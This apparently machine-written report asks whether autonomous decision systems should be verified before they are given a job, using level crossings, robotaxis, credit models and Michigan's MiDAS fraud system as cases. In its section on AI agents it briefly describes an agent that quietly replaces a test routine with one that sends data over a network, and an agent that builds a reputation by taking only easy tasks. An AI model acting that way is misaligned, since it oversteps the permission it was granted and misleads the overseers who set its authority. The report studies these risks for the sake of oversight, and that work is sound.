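# Verifying an autonomous decision system before giving it a specific job

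## What is an autonomous decision system, and what does verifying it for a purpose mean?

An autonomous decision system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and programs that trade shares faster than anyone could follow. Verifying such a system for a purpose means showing, with evidence, that it does what that job requires. Industry routinely verifies ordinary hardware and software, but a system that makes its own decisions in changing surroundings is harder to verify because it meets more situations than anyone can test one by one. People therefore disagree about how much evidence it needs before it starts work and whether anyone can get that evidence.

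An automatic level crossing is a small example of an autonomous decision system. In the 1960s British Railways began to replace gates worked by a keeper with automatic half-barriers, and the Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) describes how they worked. An approaching train struck a treadle beside the track and completed an electric circuit through the rails. Red lights flashed and bells rang for 8 seconds. The barriers then took 8 seconds to come down across the near half of the road, and the fastest train permitted on the line arrived 8 seconds later. At Hixon, in Staffordshire, the treadles were 1,000 yards from the crossing, which a train at the maximum speed of 85 miles an hour covered in 24 seconds. The signalman could monitor the barriers from his box but could not work them. The train driver could do little, because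 a 400-ton train at full speed needed 1,520 yards to stop. Once the controller had acted or failed to act, nobody on the railway could correct an error in time.

### Autonomy, automation and advice

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous only if it does more than run by itself. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for systems that make independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. It calls a robot in an assembly plant automated because, although the robot may work alone and even intelligently, its makers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict every decision it will make. Automated machines can still cope with variation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that their designers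 anticipate the variation and build in the response, and often arrange the workplace so that the machine has little left to decide.

The barrier controller falls between the two. It follows a rule as fixed as any in a factory, and the railway side of the crossing is fairly orderly, but the road side is open to cattle, fog, impatient drivers and other unpredictable conditions. Strictly speaking, it is closer to automation. It is a useful example here because it decides each case without asking anyone and is simple enough to understand completely.

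In decision support, the system recommends and a person decides. It can be hard to tell whether the person really decides. A speaker recorded on openparliament.ca, a site that publishes the proceedings of Canada's Parliament, used the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person looks at each result for three to five seconds. On this view, human involvement counts only when the person has the time, training and support to understand the decision. If a clerk clicks "accept" every four seconds, the software is in effect making the decisions, even if the rules name the clerk as the decision-maker.

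Autonomy comes in degrees. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, separate its level from its scope. The level depends on how much a person must be involved, from an operator who does everything to a system that never needs one. The scope is the range of functions the system handles. A robot vacuum cleaner that schedules its cleaning around the owner's day has greater scope than one that only crosses the room and avoids the furniture. A larger scope can make a high level harder to achieve, so designers often keep the scope small.

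Autonomy also depends on a system's role, not on its software alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make this case for AI agents, programs built on AI models that can browse the web or run code for a user. They grade autonomy in five levels, according to the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one may have a great deal if its task is simple. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead defines autonomy as the most complex class of task that an agent can finish unaided with acceptable reliability. That is useful to measure, but it treats autonomy as a property of the system, whereas this section is about autonomy that people grant. The same program can be an autonomous decision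 system in one office and an adviser in another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may hold broad permissions and still perform badly. Verification is supposed to make the permissions a system receives depend on its reliability.

### Stating the job

A system's purpose is the specific job people give it, including which decisions it makes, about whom or what, and under which conditions. The barrier controller's purpose is to decide when to close and reopen the road at one crossing over two tracks, for trains of up to 85 miles an hour and for road users who can clear the crossing in time.

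A specification states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to check. For example, the American federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Activation of warning system* says that crossing equipment must always give at least 20 seconds' warning before a through train in normal operation occupies the crossing. A specification for the British barrier might require the lights to start at least 24 seconds before any train arrives, and the barriers to be down at least 8 seconds before it arrives and stay down until its last vehicle has passed. Anyone with a stopwatch can check that. "Keep road users safe" is not a specification, because two inspectors could watch the same train go by and disagree about whether the system had done so. Leahy and colleagues treat precise, consistent and complete requirements as a precondition of any verification, but add that conduct anyone would recognise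 as reasonable is often very hard to write down.

The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the system should work and for which people have verified it. Carmakers call this the operational design domain, and it may limit a self-driving car to certain roads, areas or times of day. The barrier's domain includes the speed of the trains, the number of tracks and, less obviously, good electrical contact between the rails and the wheels of every train.

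Checking a decision requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the system. For a barrier controller, this is where the train actually was. The controller's own log cannot serve as the ground truth, because a controller that missed a train will have logged an empty track.

Once people have the ground truth, they can count failures. The failure rate is the share of decisions that violate the specification, or the number of violations per hour or mile. A sample requirement in Leahy and colleagues allows less than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight, on major highways. The number would mean little without those conditions. At Hixon about 26 trains passed each day, or about 9,500 a year, so one late closing in a year would be a failure rate of about 1 in 9,500. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Grade Crossing Safety* distinguishes an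 activation failure, in which drivers get less than 20 seconds' warning or none, from a false activation, in which a defect sets off the warning although the road is safe to cross. A false activation delays people but an activation failure can kill them, so a single rate covering both would hide how often the dangerous failures happen.

### Conformance and validation

Verification, as used here, means showing both that the system meets its specification (conformance) and that the specification serves the purpose (validation). The software engineer Barry Boehm wrote about this distinction in 1984, and course slides from UC Irvine still teach it as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

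Engineers use "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Many, including Leahy and colleagues, use "verification" to mean only conformance and treat validation as a separate subject. The Irvine slides also give a formal definition of validation, compliance with the software requirements, which sounds a lot like conformance. In NASA's software handbook, validation means checking whether the requirements include the right behaviours, which is closer to the sense needed here.

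In a conformance failure, the system does not meet its specification. At the crossing, for example, a worn relay could delay the lights so that they start 15 seconds before the train arrives instead of the specified 24. The specification is sound, so an engineer can find the fault by timing the lights with a stopwatch and fix it by replacing the relay.

Hixon was the other kind. On 6 January 1968, a road transporter 148 feet long, carrying a 120-ton transformer, was moving over the crossing at about two miles an hour while its crew checked the clearance under the overhead wires. An express with some 300 passengers hit it at about 75 miles an hour, and eleven people died. According to the Ministry of Transport report, the automatic apparatus "operated without fault". The crossing measured 30 feet from the nearer barrier to the farthest rail, so the transporter had to travel 178 feet before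 its tail was clear. At two miles an hour that takes about a minute, but the specification guaranteed only 24 seconds' warning.

The drivers made a mistake, but the specification was also at fault because it relied on strangers reading and obeying a notice. The notice at the crossing told anyone with an exceptional or heavy load to telephone the signalman first, and nobody did. The transport minister, Richard Marsh, told the Commons that the inquiry had found this to be the immediate cause of the accident. He also accepted a share of the responsibility for his ministry, which "had not sufficiently appreciated the hazard" of slow, abnormal vehicles (Hansard, 1968). Neither the crew nor their police escort had noticed the sign or knew how short the warning was. Validation should test whether people will notice and follow an instruction that safety depends on.

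The short warning was also deliberate. Gates worked by keepers had held up traffic for three or four minutes per passenger train, and part of the ministry's purpose for the new barriers was to shorten that delay. That may be why the first remedy kept the 24-second warning and changed the rules for lorries carrying special loads. A written answer that November in Hansard (1968) records that every order permitting a special load now required its driver or attendant to telephone for permission to cross. When a specification does not serve the purpose, people can narrow the purpose, as they did here, or rewrite the specification.

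### When conditions change

A system can also pass every check and then face different conditions in use. At the Norwich Road level crossing in Norfolk, a more elaborate controller ran the barriers. It sent a low-voltage signal along the rails, and the wheels and axles of an approaching train closed the circuit. The controller estimated the train's speed and distance from how the circuit changed, and closed the road a set time before the train was due. The railway had begun using this equipment on the line in 2000. In November 2019, a new fleet of trains entered regular service there. Their unworn, near-identical wheels all ran on the same narrow band of rail, and that autumn a film of crushed leaves insulated the rails.

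*Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), shows why ground truth has to come from outside the system. On the evening of 24 November, the barriers at a level crossing rose in front of an approaching train. Two cars crossed, and the second was clear less than half a second before the train reached the crossing. The crossing's controller kept its detailed data only until the next train passed, so investigators worked from the signalling record and the train's data recorder and forward camera. The controller had registered the train correctly at 1,280 metres but stopped registering its approach at 515 metres. A timer then ran for 16 seconds, and the barriers rose with the train 200 metres away. Technicians tested the crossing that night and found it working as designed.

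The change of trains was only part of the cause. In the press release for RAIB's *Report 15/2020* (2020), the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, Simon French, called the installation "a poor piece of engineering" that luck had protected for years. Leaf fall was predictable, yet the timer still had the manufacturer's default setting. The new trains took the controller outside the conditions in which it had worked, and also showed how weak the earlier evidence for it had been.

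### Four states of the evidence

A system can be in at least four different states, though people often talk as if it were either verified or unsafe. The crossings provide examples of most of these states.

A system is verified when the evidence covers both conformance and validation for a stated purpose and operating domain. In regulated industries, engineers often present this evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. A system may be verifiable but not yet verified. For example, under the British procedure of the 1960s, the railway had to keep an attendant at a newly converted crossing until it passed a site inspection. During those weeks, the railway did not yet have enough reason to remove the attendant, even though nobody had any particular reason to distrust the barriers.

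Norwich Road was in a worse state on the morning of 25 November, because there was now evidence that the system did not work. The railway cut the speed limit there to 20 miles an hour and had people operate the barriers by hand. Engineers then changed the timers and fitted treadles. Contractors monitored the crossing for four weeks, and normal running resumed at the end of December.

The last possibility is that a system is unverifiable in practice. Suppose a ministry demanded proof, by observation alone, that the Hixon barriers closed late no more than once in ten million trains. At 26 trains a day, ten million trains would take more than a thousand years to pass. The barriers might well be that good, but nobody could find out by watching them. Whether a system can be verified therefore depends on what evidence people can gather with the time and money available, and on the purpose at least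 as much as on the machine. It is a mistake to treat a system that nobody can verify as one that has been shown to fail. The opposite mistake, treating a long run without accidents, such as Norwich Road had, as verification when nobody has checked anything, is probably more common.

### The claim

This report examines the claim that people may give an autonomous decision system a purpose only after verifying it for that purpose, and that such verification is possible for some narrow purposes.

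The claim that verification is necessary, and possible for some narrow purposes, combines two statements that need separate arguments. Whether verification is necessary is a judgement about risk and about what people owe to those the system affects, so no test of a machine could settle it. Whether verification is possible is a question of fact that has to be answered for each purpose. Neither statement implies the other. Someone could accept that verification is necessary, conclude that nobody can verify anything worth automating, and so oppose every such system. Someone else could agree that engineers can verify a crossing barrier but deny that a railway must wait until they have, especially if the arrangement the barrier replaces is also dangerous. When Marsh reported to the Commons on the Hixon accident, he reminded members that accidents at crossings with keepers had killed about eight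 people a year.

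## Why should verification come before the system is given the job?

The deaths at crossings with keepers show that people can also come to harm while a replacement waits for approval, so a rule that makes everyone wait needs an argument. The argument for verifying first has four premises:

1. Handing a decision to a system removes the human check at the moment of deciding.
2. Whoever hands the decision over owes the people it affects good reason to expect the system to work.
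3. Only evidence about this system in this use can supply that reason.
4. Where errors are grave or irreversible, the evidence must exist before the use begins.

Together, these reasons imply that nobody should give a system a job where errors could be grave or irreversible until someone has verified it for that job. They apply less to jobs where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

### The human check

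When a person approves each decision, a machine's error does harm only if that person misses it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People discovered the mistake by comparing one warning system with another. If the computers had been able to launch on their own readings, nobody would have made that comparison.

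That check worked because people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. Many human checks have neither. Removing a clerk who clicks "accept" every four seconds would take away very little protection, which means someone should have verified the software sooner.

Human judgement can also come earlier. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions, and proposes the same for AI agents. A shop manager may approve a rule that refunds under £20 need no signature, and never look at a single refund. The manager can read that rule and work out what it will do. Someone who approves a complex program often cannot predict its behaviour by reading it, and has to find out another way.

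People can also correct some decisions afterwards, through an appeal or a repayment. This works only if somebody notices the error while there is still time to undo it, and at Hixon there was no time.

### What people owe to those affected

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up work. Delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, which makes someone accountable for the outcome. For example, a hospital that lets a program set drug doses is still accountable to its patients.

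The hospital owes its patients good reason to expect the program to work, but not a guarantee. Whether it has met that duty depends on what people knew, or could have found out, when they handed over the decision. Installing an untested program is therefore reckless even if it happens to harm nobody, while a hospital that tested the program thoroughly may have done nothing wrong if a very rare fault later appears.

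The duty to verify a system first has limits. Someone who lets a program sort their own photographs risks only their own property, and volunteers in a trial may knowingly accept an untested system. The duty is strongest where people bear a risk they have not accepted and cannot easily avoid, as drivers at a level crossing do.

Verification should come first because a system's owner cannot make up for every harm by paying compensation afterwards. Relying on compensation is reasonable for some harms, such as a wrong fee that a company can refund. But money cannot restore a life or months spent in jail, and compensation also depends on the victims knowing that something went wrong. A job applicant whom a program rejects by mistake will probably never find out.

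Whether a system "works" also depends on how the job is done now. An error rate of 2% could be much better or much worse than the current method's. Comparing total errors may not be enough, because a new system may make fewer errors overall but more about people who were previously safe from them.

### Evidence about this system in this use

Self-driving taxis show why the evidence needs to be so specific. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes of a kind that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the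 rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

The average hides large differences between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin. Waymo was still testing in Austin and had driven few miles there, so the Austin figure does not show whether its cars were better or worse than human drivers. An official in Austin who relied on the average would have relied mainly on the cars' record in other cities.

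The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the study also covered no freeway driving. TechSpot reports that Waymo has since recalled almost 3,900 cars for driving into freeway construction zones. Fifty million miles of driving on city streets had not directly tested how the cars would handle those zones.

Systems change too, sometimes without their owners doing anything. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which a routine update to a credit model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal.

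AI agents may change while they work. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user allows to diagnose a failed test. The agent might later replace its local test routine with one that sends data over a network. Its past success is then evidence about an earlier version of the agent. Even an unchanged agent can need fresh evidence if it moves from editing code to releasing it, because the same mistake can do more damage.

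A good reputation is weaker evidence still. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build one up by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Evidence about one car is good evidence about another with the same software and sensors on similar roads, so people don't have to test every copy of a system on every street. Anyone who wants to reuse the evidence should have to show that the two cases are alike in the respects that affect failure.

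### Evidence before use

If a program files an email in the wrong folder, its owner can move the email and learn something about the program, so early use is a low-risk way to gather evidence. But a program that gives patients drugs could kill someone with its first error, so verification should come before use.

*Toward a Science of Intent* states this as a rule: an agent may take an action only if the probability that the action meets all the requirements is at least α(R), where R measures the severity of the action and α never falls as R rises. For example, an office might require 90% confidence before a program files a document and 99.9% before it pays out a deposit. The rule does not specify how high the threshold should be, and most of the disagreement is about that.

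Small errors can also become serious when they accumulate, and whether they can be reversed depends partly on who is monitoring the system. An official can restore one wrongly stopped benefit payment in a minute, but if a program stops ten thousand payments before anyone notices, some families will have missed their rent.

The main difficulty with verifying first is that grave and irreversible harm also happens during the delay. Patients die of human dosing errors, and passengers die in cars with human drivers. Verifying first therefore has to be a presumption rather than an absolute rule, and someone can overcome it by showing that the delay would allow more harm than the test would prevent.

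### What a test is worth

Decision theorists make this comparison by calculating the value of information, which is how much better people can expect to do if they learn something before they choose. Suppose a supplier offers a program to an office that decides 10,000 cases a year. The program's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. A test would reveal the rate, and staff would keep deciding the cases while it runs.

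If the office uses the program untested, it should expect an error rate of 5.5%, halfway between the two possibilities. If it tests first, it can adopt the program at 1% and keep its staff otherwise. The result depends on how often the staff make mistakes:

| Expected error rate | Staff err in 4% of cases | Staff err in 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the staff | 4% | 8% |
| Use the program untested | 5.5% | 5.5% |
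| Test first: during the test | 4% | 8% |
| Test first: after the test | 2.5% | 4.5% |

If staff err in 4% of cases, testing first is clearly better. The error rate after testing is the average of 1% and 4%, or 2.5%, which means 250 errors a year instead of the 550 expected from the untested program. The delay adds no errors compared with immediate use, because staff make fewer errors than the untested program would make on average.

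If staff err in 8% of cases, the untested program already has a lower expected error rate, at 5.5%. Testing first would eventually reduce the rate to 4.5%, but the office would keep the 8% rate until the test ended. If the test takes up a share t of the period of use, counted from the day of the offer, the average error rate is 8t + 4.5(1 − t). This is lower than the untested program's 5.5% only if t is less than 2/7, or about 29%. Over seven years, the test would have to take less than two.

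The same calculation works for other numbers. If the program's good and bad rates are g and b, equally likely, and the human rate h lies between them, testing first beats immediate use when

t < (b − h) / (h − g).

The numerator is the harm the test prevents if the program is bad, and the denominator is the benefit the office gives up during the delay if the program is good. If the staff erred in 12% of cases, the program would be an improvement at either rate, so the test could not change the decision.

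The answer can reverse if the program's errors are more severe than the staff's. Suppose each one does twice as much harm, perhaps because the program acts before anyone can stop it. Its average error rate is then equivalent to a staff error rate of 11%, which is worse than the staff's actual 8%. In that case, the office should keep its staff until it has the test result, however long the test takes.

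The example favors testing by assuming that the test is always right. It also leaves out learning during use. If the office could learn the program's error rate just as quickly by watching it work, and its staff erred in 8% of cases, it would do better to start using the program at once. The case for waiting is strongest when people already do the job fairly well, or when errors are hard to notice or undo.

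### Waiting costs lives

The best-known objection to waiting comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they modelled American road deaths over several decades. The model's inputs include how quickly people adopt self-driving cars, how quickly the cars improve, and how much people drive.

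Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in every one. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver. Buyers are wary at first, but the cars improve with experience and are about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

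This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a much weaker one against verification, because the model's starting assumption is that the cars are 10% safer on the day they go on sale. Kalra herself asked how anyone would know, before a car was in widespread use, that it had reached a particular level of safety. A regulator who wanted to follow the early scenario would need enough evidence to tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous.

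Kalra also thought that the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. A public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and that might cause the greatest loss of life in the end. (RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.)

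Part of the objection still holds, because collecting evidence takes time. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put American road deaths at about 108 a day in 2024. They also explain that a new technology has no road record at first, so its safety has to be estimated from tests. As of December 2025, they knew of only one company, their employer Waymo, that had published enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis of its driverless cars.

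One historical comparison is the airbag, which also acts without human approval. By one estimate, airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009. American regulators estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Engineers reduced some of the dangers only after airbags were in use. A rule against using airbags until nobody could find a fault in them would have led to far more deaths than it prevented. But manufacturers had evidence that airbags worked before installing them, and a crash test can show fairly well whether a bag inflates in time.

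The balance also changes as evidence comes in. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Given that record, a city with similar roads would need a good reason to make people wait for more proof. But Waymo's figures are very weak evidence that another company's cars are safe if that company has published no comparable record.

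### People are not verified either

Another objection is that the rule sets a double standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, complained in response to the IIHS study that people had expected self-driving cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths. The Colorado transport department's notice *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* reproduces his statement.

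Drivers take a test, and doctors sit examinations and then work under supervision for years. These checks are short compared with a lifetime of decisions, but they rely on a great deal of background knowledge about people. An examiner who watches a learner driver for half an hour can assume that the learner recognises a child in an unusual costume, fears a collision and will be much the same person tomorrow. The examiner cannot assume any of this about a machine. A program that passes the same examination has shown that it can answer the questions, but the examination does not test many abilities that human candidates almost always have.

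A careless driver endangers the people near one car, but a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of cars on the same day, and a reviewer who sees only a few decisions may miss the pattern. It is therefore reasonable to hold the software to a higher standard of evidence than a person, even if each of its decisions is no more dangerous.

Still, the objection is partly right. Many managers choose staff, and many officials assess claims, without anyone ever measuring how often they are wrong. The calculation above can't be done without that figure, because a human error rate of 4% gives a completely different answer from one of 8%. Verifying a system properly therefore often requires measuring the human error rate for the first time.

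Comparing the system with human drivers also means choosing which drivers. TechSpot notes that the average driver in the IIHS comparison includes people who are tired, distracted or impaired, so the result may not show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The average is the right benchmark for counting lives saved if the cars replace average drivers, but it may be too easy if they replace professional taxi drivers.

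### Cheap and reversible uses

Tomašev and colleagues say that the amount of checking should depend on the task. A company could reasonably consider all this excessive for a program that sorts its photographs. Three of the task characteristics that the researchers list matter most here. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Reversibility is how far people can undo the task's effects. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result.

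The proposal would let agents hold standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and reversible effects. Sending an email, for example, is not reversible, though drafting one is. In fields such as healthcare, an agent would get permission only for the immediate task and only while it lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. Agents can skip the whole procedure for tasks so short, certain and unimportant that it would take more effort than they are worth.

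Reversibility also determines what happens after a failure. If the effects are reversible, the system can hand the task to another agent automatically. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system has to stop at once or call in a person.

The proposal's strictest requirement is that people should delegate a task only if they can check its outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, they should divide the task into smaller parts until they can test each part or formally prove it correct. One weakness is that every part may pass while the whole still fails, just as every paragraph of a contract can be valid even though two of them contradict each other.

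Checking a system's outcomes sometimes makes it unnecessary to verify the system beforehand. If an agent writes mathematical proofs and a reliable proof checker rejects the bad ones before anyone relies on them, nobody needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes. People have to verify the checker instead, because it in effect determines which proofs are used. This works well for proofs and some kinds of code, but not for a decision to brake, because the outcome is known only after the decision has taken effect.

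### Limits on authority

Several proposals from 2026 turn the argument into rules for companies that use AI agents. Han suggests an "authority ceiling", a limit on what an institution may let a system do, based on the evidence the institution keeps rather than on the system's capability. A bank might use the same model to summarise a loan application, recommend terms, act with approval or refuse the loan on its own, but it needs far more evidence when the model decides alone. Han predicts that as models improve, the authority banks give them will level off once the available evidence can't support any more, and sooner when the stakes are higher.

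The evidence Han has in mind is mostly records that let an auditor reconstruct and explain a decision months later. Such records are valuable, but a bank could have perfect records of terrible decisions. In one of Han's experiments on real credit applications, a system was perfectly reproducible even after it had stopped distinguishing between cases. So before a bank uses a system, it also needs to know that the system makes good decisions.

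Zhang and Zhang propose a stricter ceiling. The user sets it when granting permission, and only a new decision by the user can change it, however well the agent performs. Below the ceiling, an agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only on specified evidence. They propose this because the agent often produces the evidence, such as passed tests and completed tasks, and would otherwise help decide how much authority it gets. They prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling, provided that a monitor outside its control sees every relevant action and correctly judges the possible effects. The proof doesn't cover whether the agent acts well within the ceiling, so the user still needs a reason to set the ceiling where it is.

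*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to trading. The owner sets limits on which accounts and instruments an agent may use and how independently it may act. Within those limits, the agent's authority rises and falls with the evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that authority should narrow when there is less evidence. For example, an agent that defends a computer network might isolate a machine for a short time on its own but need an operator's confirmation to change the security rules permanently.

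Current practice varies between organisations. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), several organisations that make safety-critical products said they limit AI to completing small pieces of code. Another let agents help write requirements, code and tests and analyse legal documents, while people mostly supervised.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, would make companies justify an agent in writing before they choose to build one. Their form asks whether:

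- the steps of the task are too open-ended to fix in advance;
- the information is unstructured, like clinical notes;
- the work involves acting in several outside systems;
- someone can detect poor progress before it causes harm;
- the team can limit the possible damage;
- the agent would beat a simpler method by a stated margin.

A good candidate meets most of these. Some conditions rule an agent out regardless of the rest, including unverifiable outcomes and irreversible or high-stakes actions.

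The team has to state the required margin before building the agent, so that the team cannot lower the standard later. In one worked example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges would have to reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. This agent passes the assessment, but a proposed code-review agent fails because the task is predictable enough for a simpler program and the agent would bring little benefit.

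The hospital example passes only because a clinician must approve every discharge and the rules forbid the agent from signing the order. A system that discharged patients on its own would probably fail under the form. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not yet tried the form on real projects, so it is unclear whether it would stop a company determined to build an agent, though it would at least leave a record of what the company had promised.

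Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research, products and marketing claims about AI agents and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify those risks. They accept semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

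How much this would forbid depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". Mitchell and colleagues describe a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A level-crossing controller does not fit this description, although it acts without approval. A coding agent that runs its programs in a sealed test environment also has constraints, which people can check. But their table of autonomy levels puts any agent that writes and runs new code in the top category, which would include the coding agent.

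The narrower ban fits the argument for verification well, because if an agent can add new abilities outside any fixed limit, a tester cannot say which system the results will apply to. The wider ban needs more support than the review provides. The review describes many ways in which autonomy can increase risk, but it does not measure how often they happen or how much a well-designed limit would reduce them. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss supporters of more autonomous AI, who expect large economic gains and help with problems such as hunger and climate change. To justify the wider ban, the harm it prevents would have to outweigh those benefits, even for an agent that had passed every test.

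### Verification does not confer the right to decide

Accuracy does not give a person or a program the authority to issue fines. If a stranger started fining people for parking badly, nobody would owe the stranger any money, even if the stranger was right every time.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. They separate the question of who may hold a power from how that person should use it and for what ends. For example, a particular magistrate may set someone's bail when a passer-by may not, and the reason has to do with how the magistrate got the job. They put the question of who may hold a power before any question about fairness, because debates about using a power fairly tend to assume that somebody should have it.

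Public acceptance does not make a system legitimate either. People may trust a system because they use it every day or because it seems objective, and they may be wrong about who controls it. Stone and Mittelstadt consider several better grounds for legitimacy and are cautiously optimistic about one of them, democratic authorisation. Another, consent, often fails because people cannot see how the system works or have no real chance to refuse it.

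They do not claim that every automated system needs a new mandate. An insurer that can lawfully set prices may already be entitled to set them with software. The problem arises when automation gives power to someone new or changes what an existing power can do. Their example is COMPAS, which estimates risk for American judges deciding whether to detain people before trial. COMPAS only advises judges, but its use gave its supplier, Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state.

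A system that decides alone could shift power through its specification. If a city uses a program to allocate public housing, someone must decide how many points a family gets for overcrowding and how many for years on the waiting list. Engineers can verify that the program applies those points correctly, and may even show that the points serve the city's stated aims. But if the supplier chose the points and no elected official approved them, families can still object that the supplier had no right to choose.

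## What happened when systems were used without being verified?

Debates about who may hold a power, and how to use it fairly, tend to assume that the system works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) called this the functionality assumption in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* and argued that it is often false. They found it among both critics and sellers of AI. Auditors of hiring software, for example, usually compare its selection rates for different groups and rarely check whether it can tell good candidates from bad ones.

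Raji and colleagues drew their evidence from a list of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped compile. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a supposedly intelligent or data-driven technology had itself failed, and sorted the failures into four classes.

Some systems are built for tasks that no system can do. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. Better engineering could not have made it work, because a face does not reveal whether a person will commit a crime.

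In other cases the task is possible, but people engineer the system badly. The Educational Testing Service, which ran English exams for students on British visas, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for somebody else. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and Britain's Home Office then cancelled students' visas. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results, and experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%.

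A system can also fail when people use it in ways its designers did not plan for. In one year, Las Vegas police used photographs unsuitable for the software in almost half of their facial recognition searches. The last class is communication failure, in which sellers exaggerate what a product can do or do not tell buyers about its limits. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition on members of Congress at the default setting, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting, but it had put that advice in manuals that users did not read.

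The paper did more to start a discussion than to settle it. It sorts failures without measuring how common they are, and it relies heavily on press reports. It also called the fear of people losing control of AI agents extremely premature, but the misbehaviour of agents in 2026 has made that judgement out of date. Since 2022, official inquiries have examined two Australian welfare systems, and doctors have measured the performance of the successor to a hospital alarm that the paper criticised. These accounts, along with court and audit records from Michigan, make it possible to ask whether a check using the data available at the time could have revealed the fault, and what it would have cost.

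### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system intended partly to identify people who had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud and to recover the money with a penalty. A state report said the system would operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

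In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps MiDAS followed. It compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who said they had made an honest mistake. MiDAS then billed the claimant for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not pay, the state took the money from tax refunds and wages.

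Fraud requires intent, which the program had no way to assess. After Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire in her online account, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. An examiner had opened her case, but the finding came from the same rule, which treated a failure to respond as fraud.

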